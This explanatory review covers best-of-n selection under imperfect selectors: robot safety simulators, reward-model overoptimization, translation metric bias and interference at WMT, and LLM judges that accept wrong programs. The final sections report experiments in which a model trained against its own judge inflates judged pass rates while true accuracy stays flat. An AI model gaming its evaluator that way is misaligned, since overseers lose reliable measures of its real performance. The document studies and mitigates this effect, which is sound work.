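The test covered 60 cases, with ten attempts at each. Without selection, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of attempts. With 75 candidates, this rose to 49.8% with the accurate simulator and 47.0% on average with the faulty ones. Safety violations fell from 10.3% of attempts to 4.5% with the accurate simulator, but only to 9.1% with the faulty ones. The faults removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations. The improvement that remained with the faulty simulators is small enough to be due to chance, but results did not get worse overall.

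True quality did fall in some groups of tasks. In one group involving simulated human hands, safe completion dropped from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task that involved handing over a soda, completion dropped from 5 of 10 attempts with 5 candidates to 1 of 10 with 75. The researchers picked these examples because they showed the effect, and the samples are small, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

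Khattar and colleagues showed more directly how selection can go wrong, using a test on saved decisions. They allowed only actions that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the most progress. The number of actually unsafe actions selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may have come from situations where none of the first 5 candidates seemed safe, because the 5-candidate count left those out. The test still shows why a safety filter can't solve the problem if it relies on the same faulty predictions as the selector.

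### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

Theorists disagree about whether choosing the highest-scoring candidate makes the best use of a pool of candidates. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that it can in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a response to a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues, including Block.

Huang and colleagues wanted to maximize average true quality, assuming that the selector's scores have a small average squared error on ordinary outputs. They proved that best-of-n falls short of what is possible in this setting, and proposed a more complicated rule that keeps the distribution of winners closer to that of ordinary outputs.

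Sriraman and Block instead aimed for the highest *win rate*, the chance that the selected output is better than an ordinary one, with ties counted as half. They measured the selector's error by how often it ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. They argue that this measure suits reward models better, since developers train them on comparisons and their scores have no natural scale. They proved that no rule that only samples and scores outputs can do much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

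Their proof considers two risks. A pool that is too small may not contain a good enough output, and selection from one that is too large favours outputs that the selector overrates. Best-of-n can make any particular output at most n times as likely as before, so if 0.1% of outputs are badly overrated, they can make up at most 5% of the winners from pools of 50. This second risk grows with n, and the best pool size is where the two balance.

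The choice between average quality and win rate matters when some outputs are disastrous. Suppose ordinary outputs have a quality between 0 and 1, but 1 in 1,000 has a quality of −100 and gets the highest score. A pool of 100 contains at least one disastrous output about 9.5% of the time. Selecting these outputs lowers the win rate by at most 9.5 percentage points, but it lowers average quality by more than 9 points, far more than selection could gain. Win rate is a reasonable goal for email drafts, but average quality is more appropriate for medical advice or a robot near people because it reflects how bad the worst outputs are.

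When outputs are simply right or wrong, the two goals are equivalent, and both analyses find that best-of-n is optimal with the right pool size. Both also find that too large a pool can do harm. Sriraman and Block report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat the more complicated rule in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But choosing n well requires some measure of true quality, which many developers lack.

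### Limiting the number of candidates

The simplest protection is to generate fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues tested this on the PPE data by splitting each task's prompts in half. If the top four of 32 answers were worse than average in one half, they chose the pool size that worked best there and tested it on the other half. Otherwise they kept all 32.

Across all 65 combinations of task and reward model, limiting the number of candidates raised accuracy by 0.85 points on average. Nearly all of this came from the six failures in programming, where the limit added an average of 9.2 points. In four of those six, the best limit was a single candidate, so the gain came from not using the selector.

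Another option, proposed by Sriraman and Block, is to draw N outputs and pick one at random from the top N/M. With 200 outputs and M = 5, the pick comes from the top 40. They prove that adding candidates doesn't weaken the method's guaranteed win rate, because M alone controls how selective the method is.

In the earlier example of the flawed mathematics selector, a random answer from the top fifth of a very large pool would be correct 67.5% of the time, and one from the top half 69%. Standard selection is correct at most 66.6% of the time and gets much worse with large pools. A ceiling on the scale has a similar effect if the developer breaks ties at random, so it limits both the damage from a bad selector and the gain from a good one.

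### Soft selection

*Soft selection* makes high-scoring candidates more likely to win without guaranteeing it. A common rule picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, setting β to 1 gives them chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. Setting it to 3 gives the top candidate a 95% chance. A β of zero makes all candidates equally likely, and a very large β almost always picks the highest scorer, as ordinary best-of-n does.

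Gui and colleagues applied this to ranks instead of raw scores on the PPE data, and chose the strength using half of the prompts. Accuracy rose by 0.68 points overall and by 9.2 points in the six failures. Limiting n gave about the same gains.

Soft selection also helped the simulated robot. The table shows Khattar and colleagues' results with 75 candidates and, for each fault, a value of β that worked well.

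| Simulator fault | β | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Objects misplaced | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are probably overstated. The researchers tried four values of β on the same 60 cases they used to report the results, so the gain from the best value is itself subject to the winner's curse. With 600 attempts per setting, differences of around 4 points could also be partly luck.

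Two of the results are also higher than the 49.8% safe completion from taking the top score from the accurate simulator. Correcting for the simulator's faults can't by itself explain that. Even the accurate score covers only the next five steps, so it is an imperfect guide to finishing the task safely, and some randomness may also help compensate for this.

Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the selector's weights on safety and progress. This prevented the fall in the group of tasks with simulated human hands. Across the cases not used to choose the weights, it improved results slightly when the arm responded too strongly and worsened them when it responded too weakly.

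### Pessimistic scoring

*Pessimistic scoring* lowers the score of any output that the selector may not be able to judge reliably. Yu and colleagues identify such outputs by how unusual they are. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network does this well for familiar kinds of answers and badly for strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness. The adjusted score is

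adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Training the network requires questions and sample answers, but no labels showing which answers are correct. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best pool size and then with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
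|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring reward | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and raised the best result by 3.3 points. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer worked even better.

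This suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding strange or badly formatted answers, not from a better estimate of when the reward model was wrong. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K questions, yet it helped on the other sets, which also fits a general preference for normal-looking answers. This preference is useful when most ordinary answers follow the instructions, but it could be harmful when the best answer is unusual, such as a short proof that few samples would contain.

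### Majority vote among the winners

When answers can be matched exactly, as in mathematics or multiple choice, a developer can run best-of-n many times and keep the most common result. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Majority of the Bests* without generating more answers. They repeatedly draw a smaller random group from a pool of 128 answers, putting each answer back after drawing it, and take the highest-scoring answer in each group. The final answer is the one selected most often.

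Suppose best-of-n selects the correct answer in 40% of runs and each of several wrong answers in at most 20%. A vote over many runs will then almost always pick the correct answer. If best-of-n instead selects one wrong answer more often than the correct one, the vote will almost always be wrong.

The groups have to be much smaller than the pool. If each group had 128 draws from 128 answers, the highest-scoring answer would appear in about 63% of the groups and win all of those, so the vote would pick the same answer as ordinary best-of-n. Groups of about the square root of n, or 11 answers here, worked nearly as well as the best size.

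The method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of answer-writing model, reward model and task. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 2.5 to 11.4 points, depending on the models. But a majority vote, which ignores the reward scores, can achieve much of this gain. In the case with the largest gain, best-of-n was correct 51.6% of the time, majority vote 60.7%, and the method 62.9%. Choosing the answer with the highest total reward score across candidates also reached 62.9%.

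For essays, open-ended advice and most code, two good outputs are rarely identical, so counting identical outputs is little help in choosing one. A developer could group outputs by meaning or behaviour, but the choice would then depend on the method used to decide which ones match.

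## Outputs chosen by one metric and read by other metrics and by people

Counting similar outputs can help select among open-ended texts, where counting identical ones rarely does. Translation researchers have long selected outputs this way, and their field has unusually good evidence about how the selected outputs do under other evaluations. Researchers can choose a translation with one of the field's many automatic metrics and score it with others. The field's annual conference, WMT, also pays people to rate translations.

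*Lexical* metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, measure how many words or characters a translation shares with a reference translation, usually written by a person. *Neural* metrics, such as COMET, MetricX and BLEURT, are models trained to predict human ratings. Most also need a reference, but *quality-estimation* (QE) metrics, such as CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, need only the source text and the translation.

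### Two ways to select a translation

*Quality-estimation (QE) reranking* is best-of-n selection with a QE metric as the selector. *Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* uses a reference-based metric without a reference. It treats every candidate as a stand-in reference, scores each candidate against all of them, and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the model's samples roughly reflect which translations are likely to be right, this candidate should also score well against a good reference translation.

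Suppose a model translates the French sentence "Le magasin ouvre à neuf heures" three times. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The shop opens at nine. | – | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| B: The store opens at nine o'clock. | 80 | – | 70 | 75 |
| C: The store is open until nine o'clock. | 60 | 70 | – | 65 |

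MBR decoding keeps B, the correct translation. But if the model had written "The store stays open until nine o'clock" instead of A, with a similarity of 95 to C and 65 to B, C would average 82.5 and B only 67.5. MBR decoding would then choose a wrong translation because two candidates contained the same mistake. If the metric gave 1 to identical texts and 0 to all others, MBR decoding would be a majority vote.

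Reranking 128 candidates takes 128 scores, while MBR decoding takes 128 × 128, or 16,384. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) found in *When is more search useful?* that the number of candidates worth generating varies a lot between sentences. With one translation model, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while others kept improving in pools of up to 1,024. They measured these gains with COMET, which they also used to select outputs in MBR decoding, and warn that such gains may not carry over to other metrics.

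Many translation studies compare the winner with *greedy decoding*, in which the model picks the most probable next token at each step. A greedy translation tends to be better than a random candidate, so a winner that only equals the greedy translation may still beat a random candidate. These comparisons therefore can't be used to calculate the retained share, which uses a random candidate as its baseline.

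### Higher metric scores and worse human ratings

Google researchers Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether translations selected by one metric can be safely evaluated with a different one. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 translations of each source text in 14 language pairs. They selected translations with each of 17 metrics in turn, three of which cover only African or Indian languages, and then scored the selected translations with the other metrics.

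Each reference-based metric gave its highest average score to the translations it had selected. This wasn't guaranteed, because MBR decoding compares candidates with each other, while the final scores used human references. Metrics from the same family also tended to give high scores to translations selected by one another. The researchers call this *metric bias*, meaning that selection raises scores on the chosen metric and related metrics more than it raises quality.

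The table shows average scores for translations chosen by MetricX-QE. Lower is better for the two MetricX metrics.

| Evaluator | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (the selector) | 1.16 | 0.35 | Better |
| MetricX | 1.58 | 0.90 | Better |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | Better |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | Better |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | Worse |
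| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | Worse |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 | Worse |

These translations scored better than greedy decoding on six of the 13 other metrics in the full comparison and worse on seven. A developer who checked them with MetricX, XCOMET or CometKiwi would have concluded that selection had worked.

In professional-style error marking, however, raters found the translations selected with MetricX-QE worse than those from greedy decoding, significantly so for translations into Malayalam. The raters marked errors in translations of 400 source texts for each of six language pairs, using MQM, which weights errors by severity and gives a total from 0 to 25, with lower totals better. The same rater marked every version of a given text, so differences in strictness between raters didn't affect the comparison.

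Other metrics had similar problems. The translations chosen by MetricX from Chinese to English were significantly worse than those from greedy decoding, as were the ones chosen by AfriCOMET-QE into Swahili and by IndicCOMET into Malayalam. Selecting with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding.

The table shows how much the human results, in MQM error points, varied by type of text for two language pairs. The last column is for an ensemble, which selected translations by combining several metrics. The averages give each type of text equal weight.

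| Text | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX | Chosen by MetricX-QE | Chosen by ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 3.28 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.60 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.06 |
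| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 1.58 |
| **Average** | **2.58** | **2.96** | **2.84** | **2.35** |

Much of the harm came from fluent translations with the wrong meaning. On the Chinese reviews, selection by MetricX-QE cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.18 points but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.20. In one example, a seller says an item hasn't shipped yet. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the item was out of stock. Both metrics scored this translation above the greedy one, which had no accuracy errors.

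Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency and style, which modern language models already provide without selection. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they used only one translation model. They also had only one rater per translation, so they couldn't measure how consistent the ratings were.

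### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) study the same problem more broadly in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They define *metric interference* as using the same or related metrics both to evaluate a system's outputs and to shape them, either by choosing outputs directly or by influencing them through training.

One experiment used MBR decoding to choose among 20 candidates from the translation model Tower-v2-7B. In English-to-Chinese translation, selecting by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points over greedy decoding but lowered BLEURT by 0.34 and chrF by 3.48. Selecting by BLEURT raised BLEURT by 1.44 and lowered COMET by 0.16. XCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX improved in both cases, so whether selection appeared to improve the translations depended on the metric used to evaluate them. In the other three language directions, the neural metrics all agreed.

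They repeated the test on Chinese-to-English translation with two LLM judges: Prometheus 2, which is general-purpose, and InstructScore, which is trained to evaluate text. The table shows changes from greedy decoding, where positive numbers are better. The columns use different scales, so only changes within a column are comparable.

| Selected by | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
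| COMET | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.74 | −0.93 |
| Prometheus 2 | +0.52 | +0.08 | −0.80 | −2.81 |
| InstructScore | +0.12 | +1.21 | −0.58 | −2.56 |

Each judge showed a large gain for its own choices and a much smaller one for the other judge's. Under Prometheus 2, for example, InstructScore's choices gained only 23% as much as Prometheus 2's own. Even these small gains may be misleading, because COMET and chrF both scored the chosen translations below those from greedy decoding. The test had no human ratings, so it can't establish which evaluators were right.

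The researchers compared two ways of improving on greedy decoding with the 7B model to see where the disagreement came from. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations when the researchers switched to a larger model, but for only about 63% when they kept the 7B model and selected with COMET. With selection, COMET rose while chrF fell for many more translations. The average disagreement between the metrics therefore came from a minority of translations.

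Human ratings from WMT24, the 2024 conference, showed the same distortion. Tower-v2, which selected its outputs with COMET, came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs but not in the human ranking. A large COMET gain was also a weaker sign of a human-rated gain for Tower-v2 than for GPT-4.

### Why related metrics are weak second evaluators

Neural translation metrics tend to be trained on similar human ratings and have similar model designs, so they can overrate the same translations (the shared error described earlier). COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75 in Pombal and colleagues' data, though some of that agreement reflects real quality.

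At WMT24, three other neural metrics were no better than COMET at ranking the COMET-selected system against the other systems. The comparison used soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when a metric matches human raters on both the order of two systems and the confidence in that order. COMET scored 0.828, CometKiwi and MetricX 0.822, and XCOMET 0.820.

The lexical metric chrF has less in common with COMET but scored only 0.596. It penalizes good translations that use different words from the reference, and MBR decoding with a neural metric may produce more such translations. A second evaluator has to be accurate as well as independent, so a fall in chrF alone is weak evidence that quality fell.

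Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores with a method called MintAdjust. It uses translations that COMET didn't select to learn how COMET's score normally relates to other metrics' scores, then predicts the score COMET would normally give each selected translation. In the main test, MintAdjust and COMET had the same accuracy, 0.828. Among only the strongest systems, MintAdjust's accuracy was 0.685, compared with 0.678 for COMET. One variant reached 0.866 across all systems, but they tried many variants on the same test data, so that figure may be too high.

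Interference was milder when a metric chose training data instead of final outputs. The researchers trained copies of a small model on 80,000 examples each, chosen from 10 million either at random or by one of three QE metrics (CometKiwi, MetricX or XCOMET). Choosing by CometKiwi raised the trained model's scores on every metric, including chrF and BLEU, in all language directions. The improvement is probably real because it appeared on such different metrics, but which QE metric seemed to have chosen the best data still depended on the metric used for scoring.

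### The human ranking at WMT25

In 2025, the conference organizers released a ranking based on automatic metrics before the human results were ready. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the ranking might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding.

The human ranking differed considerably from the automatic one. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the system Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair. In the human ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, while Shy-hunyuan-MT was joint first for Italian and Korean, second for Russian and Czech, and between eighth and twelfth for Japanese.

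Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it to score well on XCOMET-XXL and on a prompt-based LLM judge, so it isn't a case of best-of-n selection. The organizers' metrics included a smaller XCOMET model and similar LLM judges, and this overlap probably explains its lead. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar falls for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking.

The largest discrepancy was for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT again led the automatic ranking, but its human score was 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. QE metrics usually don't take the intended language or dialect as input, so they are likely to miss this error. Combining several such metrics wouldn't fix the problem.

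### Selecting with several metrics

An ensemble can also make the selection more reliable. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric, then chose the one with the best average rank. If one candidate ranks 1st, 1st and 90th on three metrics and another ranks 5th, 6th and 4th, the second wins with an average rank of 5, compared with 30.7 for the first. A candidate that one metric greatly overrates is less likely to win under this method.

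The best ensemble in the human evaluation combined neural and lexical metrics whose licences permit commercial use. Across all six language pairs, raters found significantly fewer errors in its choices than in greedy translations (p < 0.001). In the two pairs in the table above, it averaged 2.35 error points, about 9% fewer than the 2.58 for greedy decoding, but it did worse than greedy decoding on news in both pairs.

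The researchers tested several ensembles and highlighted the best, so its measured advantage may be slightly inflated. But the p-value is small enough that this selection is unlikely to explain the result. In the shipping example, two metrics favoured the out-of-stock translation, but low scores from other metrics outweighed them.

A version that needs less computation first used QE metrics to cut the pool to 32 candidates, then applied MBR decoding with other metrics. The second step takes 1,024 comparisons per metric instead of the 16,384 needed for the full pool. Raters found fewer errors in this version's translations than in greedy ones for German news, reviews and speech, but more for Chinese news and manuals.

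### Whether the winner beats a random candidate

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with a random candidate. Qwen2.5 models of five sizes translated from English to Japanese, and CometKiwi selected the highest-scoring of 1,024 samples. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 text segments for each model size, marking errors and giving overall scores from 0 to 100.

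| Model size (parameters) | Single sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection improved the human score at every model size, but by less for the two largest models. If the gains on individual segments had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 50 segments would have a standard error of 3.5 points. Chance could then explain the gains for the two largest models but not those for the two smallest.

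These results are compatible with the finding that selection by a single metric failed to beat greedy decoding, because the baseline here was a random sample, which is easier to beat, and the smallest models had much more room for improvement. Tan and colleagues had people rate only single samples and winners from pools of 1,024, so quality may have peaked at a pool size in between. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, while neural metrics kept rising.

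The lexical metrics underestimated the gain for Japanese. Under BLEU and chrF++, small models with selection never overtook larger models without it, but human raters often scored the small models higher. For example, raters gave the 7-billion-parameter model with selection 67.4 and the 14-billion-parameter model without it 60.2.

For Icelandic, the lexical metrics were probably more trustworthy than the neural ones. As the pool grew, neural scores rose steadily while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. Qwen2.5 often wrote garbled Icelandic. No one rated these translations, but Tan and colleagues examined them and found severe mixing with other languages, such as Chinese, which a developer using only neural metrics would have missed.

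In the newest test, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, measured how well selectors choose among translations from strong systems. They took about 200 English texts for each of two target languages and drew eight translations of each text from the WMT25 systems. They then checked how often a selector's first choice also had the highest human score. A random pick would succeed 12.5% of the time if no translations tied.

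| Selector | Method | Best choice, Chinese | Best choice, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Pairwise | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Pairwise | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Pairwise | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL | Separate scores | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | Separate scores | 15.2% | 11.0% |

The LLM judges compared every pair of translations in both orders, which took 56 comparisons for eight candidates. They clearly beat the metrics for Russian. For Chinese, their advantage in picking the best translation was small and could be due to chance, but they ranked the whole pool much better. The Kendall correlation with human rankings, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.17 to 0.22 for the judges in the table and at most 0.05 for any metric.

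Wu and colleagues credit pairwise comparison for the improvement. But their LLM judges were also different and probably more capable models than the metrics, and the study didn't test the same LLMs scoring each output separately. The results show that these judges were better selectors here, but not how much pairwise comparison contributed.

Noise in the human ratings also limits how well any selector can do in this test. At WMT25, two annotators' scores for the same translations had an average correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian. If their errors were independent, even a perfect evaluator's correlation with the average of two ratings would be about 0.61 for Chinese and 0.73 for Russian. This noise can't explain why the metrics did so much worse than the LLM judges on the same ratings. One possible reason is that some WMT25 systems had used such metrics in training or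 reranking, which inflated their metric scores.

CometKiwi-22's near-random choices here are consistent with its earlier success with Qwen2.5. There it chose among 1,024 samples from one model, many of them poor, whereas here it had only eight translations, mostly from strong systems. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues measured how often selectors picked the best translation rather than how many points better their choices were than a random one.

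People also preferred the selected outputs in OpenAI's summarization and WebGPT experiments. In the summarization experiments, selection by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selection by a reward model, which had the advantage of being trained on people's comparisons of similar summaries.

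## When a different judge accepts the same wrong answers

Translation metrics trained on similar human ratings can overrate the same outputs, and so can LLM judges from different developers. Programming problems are useful for measuring this because unit tests show which programs work. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou of the Institute of Science Tokyo tested judges that see only the problem and the candidate solution.

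### Choosing among 16 programs

Zhou used 120 recent programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem and then acted as the judge, accepting or rejecting each program. The selector picked at random among the accepted ones. The *judge–truth gap* is the share of selected programs that the judge accepts minus the share that pass the hidden unit tests.

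| Candidates | Judge accepts the winner | Winner passes the tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.588 |

With 16 candidates, the judge approved nearly nine in ten of the selected programs, but fewer than three in ten worked. The gap between these two rates has a 95% interval of 0.506 to 0.669. Repeating the experiment with newly generated programs gave similar results.

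The gap grows because the judge needs to accept only one of the 16 programs, which is also why winners so often have full marks on a crowded scale. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong program, then on a problem the model never solves, it accepts at least one program, and therefore the winner, 97% of the time.

The judge had some ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. When Zhou checked single programs for the same problems, the judge accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 44.5% of the wrong ones. Yet selection raised the true pass rate by only 2 points. One likely reason is that much of the judge's accuracy came from differences between problems, which don't help it choose among programs for the same problem. Selection also could not help in some pools, because their programs were all correct or all wrong.

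### Calculating the gap

Let a be the share of programs that are correct. The *false-positive rate*, F, is the share of wrong programs that the judge accepts, and the *false-negative rate*, N, is the share of correct programs that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

a(1 − N) + (1 − a)F

Subtracting the true pass rate, a, gives

gap = (1 − a)F − aN

In the check of single programs, 30.1% of the programs were correct (a = 0.301). The judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs (F = 0.445) and rejected about 11.9% of the correct ones (N ≈ 0.119). Accepting wrong programs raised its pass rate by 0.699 × 0.445, or 0.311, and rejecting correct ones lowered it by 0.301 × 0.119, or 0.036, which left a gap of 0.275 between the pass rate and the share of correct programs. The gap is larger than the 0.20 in the table mainly because the check counted only programs with a readable verdict.

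The same formula applies to the winners from pools of 16. About 71% of them were wrong, and the gap was 0.588, so the judge must have accepted at least 83% of the wrong winners (0.588/0.71).

The gap is at most 1 − a, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. This bound follows from the definitions and holds for any judge, so it isn't falsifiable, although Zhou calls it that. Experiments can only test how close the gap comes to it. The bound is still useful because it means a judge can't overstate quality by much if the model is nearly always right.

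A judge can make many errors and still have a small gap, because the wrong programs it accepts can offset the correct ones it rejects. If 30% of programs are correct, a judge that accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 47% of the correct ones has a gap of about zero. A developer therefore needs to know both error rates.

### Other judges and other instructions

Zhou then had other judges score the same 1,920 programs. Some judges scored them under both a strict and a lenient instruction. The table shows the gap with 16 candidates.

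| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (wrote the programs) | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

When Zhou checked Llama on single programs, the instruction's wording mostly changed how many programs the judge accepted and did little to help it distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. A strict instruction made it reject every wrong program, but also 90% of the correct ones. With a more lenient instruction, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. The negative gaps for the strict Llama and Ministral judges therefore may not mean that they solved the problem.

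The table shows that several judges would overstate quality if used as selectors. Because each judge chose its own winners, the table doesn't show how often a second judge accepts the first judge's winners. The check of single programs comes closer to measuring that. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted the same wrong program 16.4% of the time, about 2.4 times as often as independent judges with the same error rates would. The two Qwen3 judges come from the same family, which may account for some of the overlap.

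A smaller test used 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each problem and judged them itself, and the gap among the winners was 0.348. The length limit cut off 21% of the answers, and 31.9% had no readable final answer. On the 300 answers without these faults, the gap for a single answer was 0.143 under the strict instruction. It was still 0.090 when Zhou counted all the faulty answers as rejected. These checks cover only single answers, so the figure for winners is less certain.

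### Training a model to satisfy its own judge

Most of Zhou's experiments involve training, not best-of-n selection. In the main one, Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer the ones it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. There was no such inflation when the training rewarded exact matches with the correct answers and everything else stayed the same. The judge's verdicts were therefore evidently the cause.

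Accuracy was so low because Zhou had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.086. The effect also varied between runs. When Gemma-3-12B was both writer and judge, the gap grew in three of five runs.

In these experiments, other judges evaluated answers that were optimized for one judge. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run with Qwen3-4B.

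| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose only about a third as much as the training judge's, so using a judge from a different model family removed some of the inflation. But after training, Llama accepted 65% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, which made it almost useless for telling them apart.

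### Why requiring agreement helps so little

If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, all three will accept only 12.5% of them. Now suppose half the wrong answers look plausible. Each judge accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest, which is still 50% overall. All three now accept 36.5%, nearly three times as many. If selection or training leaves only the plausible wrong answers, all three accept 73%.

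Zhou states this as a general result. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) be the three judges' chances of accepting it. Then, averaging over wrong answers,

average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ F₁ × F₂ × F₃

where F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the judges' separate false-positive rates. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same measure of plausibility and that greater plausibility never makes any of them less likely to accept. It also assumes that their verdicts are independent once plausibility is fixed. Under these assumptions, a majority vote has the same weakness, because making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's chance of accepting them.

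The first assumption is the most doubtful, because a judge that runs the program or works out the answer has information beyond how plausible the candidate looks. The third could also be wrong in a way that helps, if one judge tends to detect exactly the mistakes that another misses.

Requiring agreement still has some value. A panel that accepts an answer only when every judge does can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member. For single programs, requiring three acceptances cut the false-positive rate to 16.4%, compared with 25.7% for the strictest judge alone. After training on GSM8K, the same requirement lowered the rate only to 55.2%, compared with 56.8%. A panel of fully independent judges with the same error rates would still have accepted 47% of those wrong answers, so the main problem there was that each judge accepted too many on its own.

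Using the panel's agreement as the training signal raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that wasn't used in training, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### How much independent evidence a panel provides

The average correlation between judges' errors gives a rough measure of how much a panel's votes overlap. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is about as variable as that of

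n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth 2.1 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5. The formula describes statistical noise, so a panel worth two independent judges can still be more or less accurate than any particular pair.

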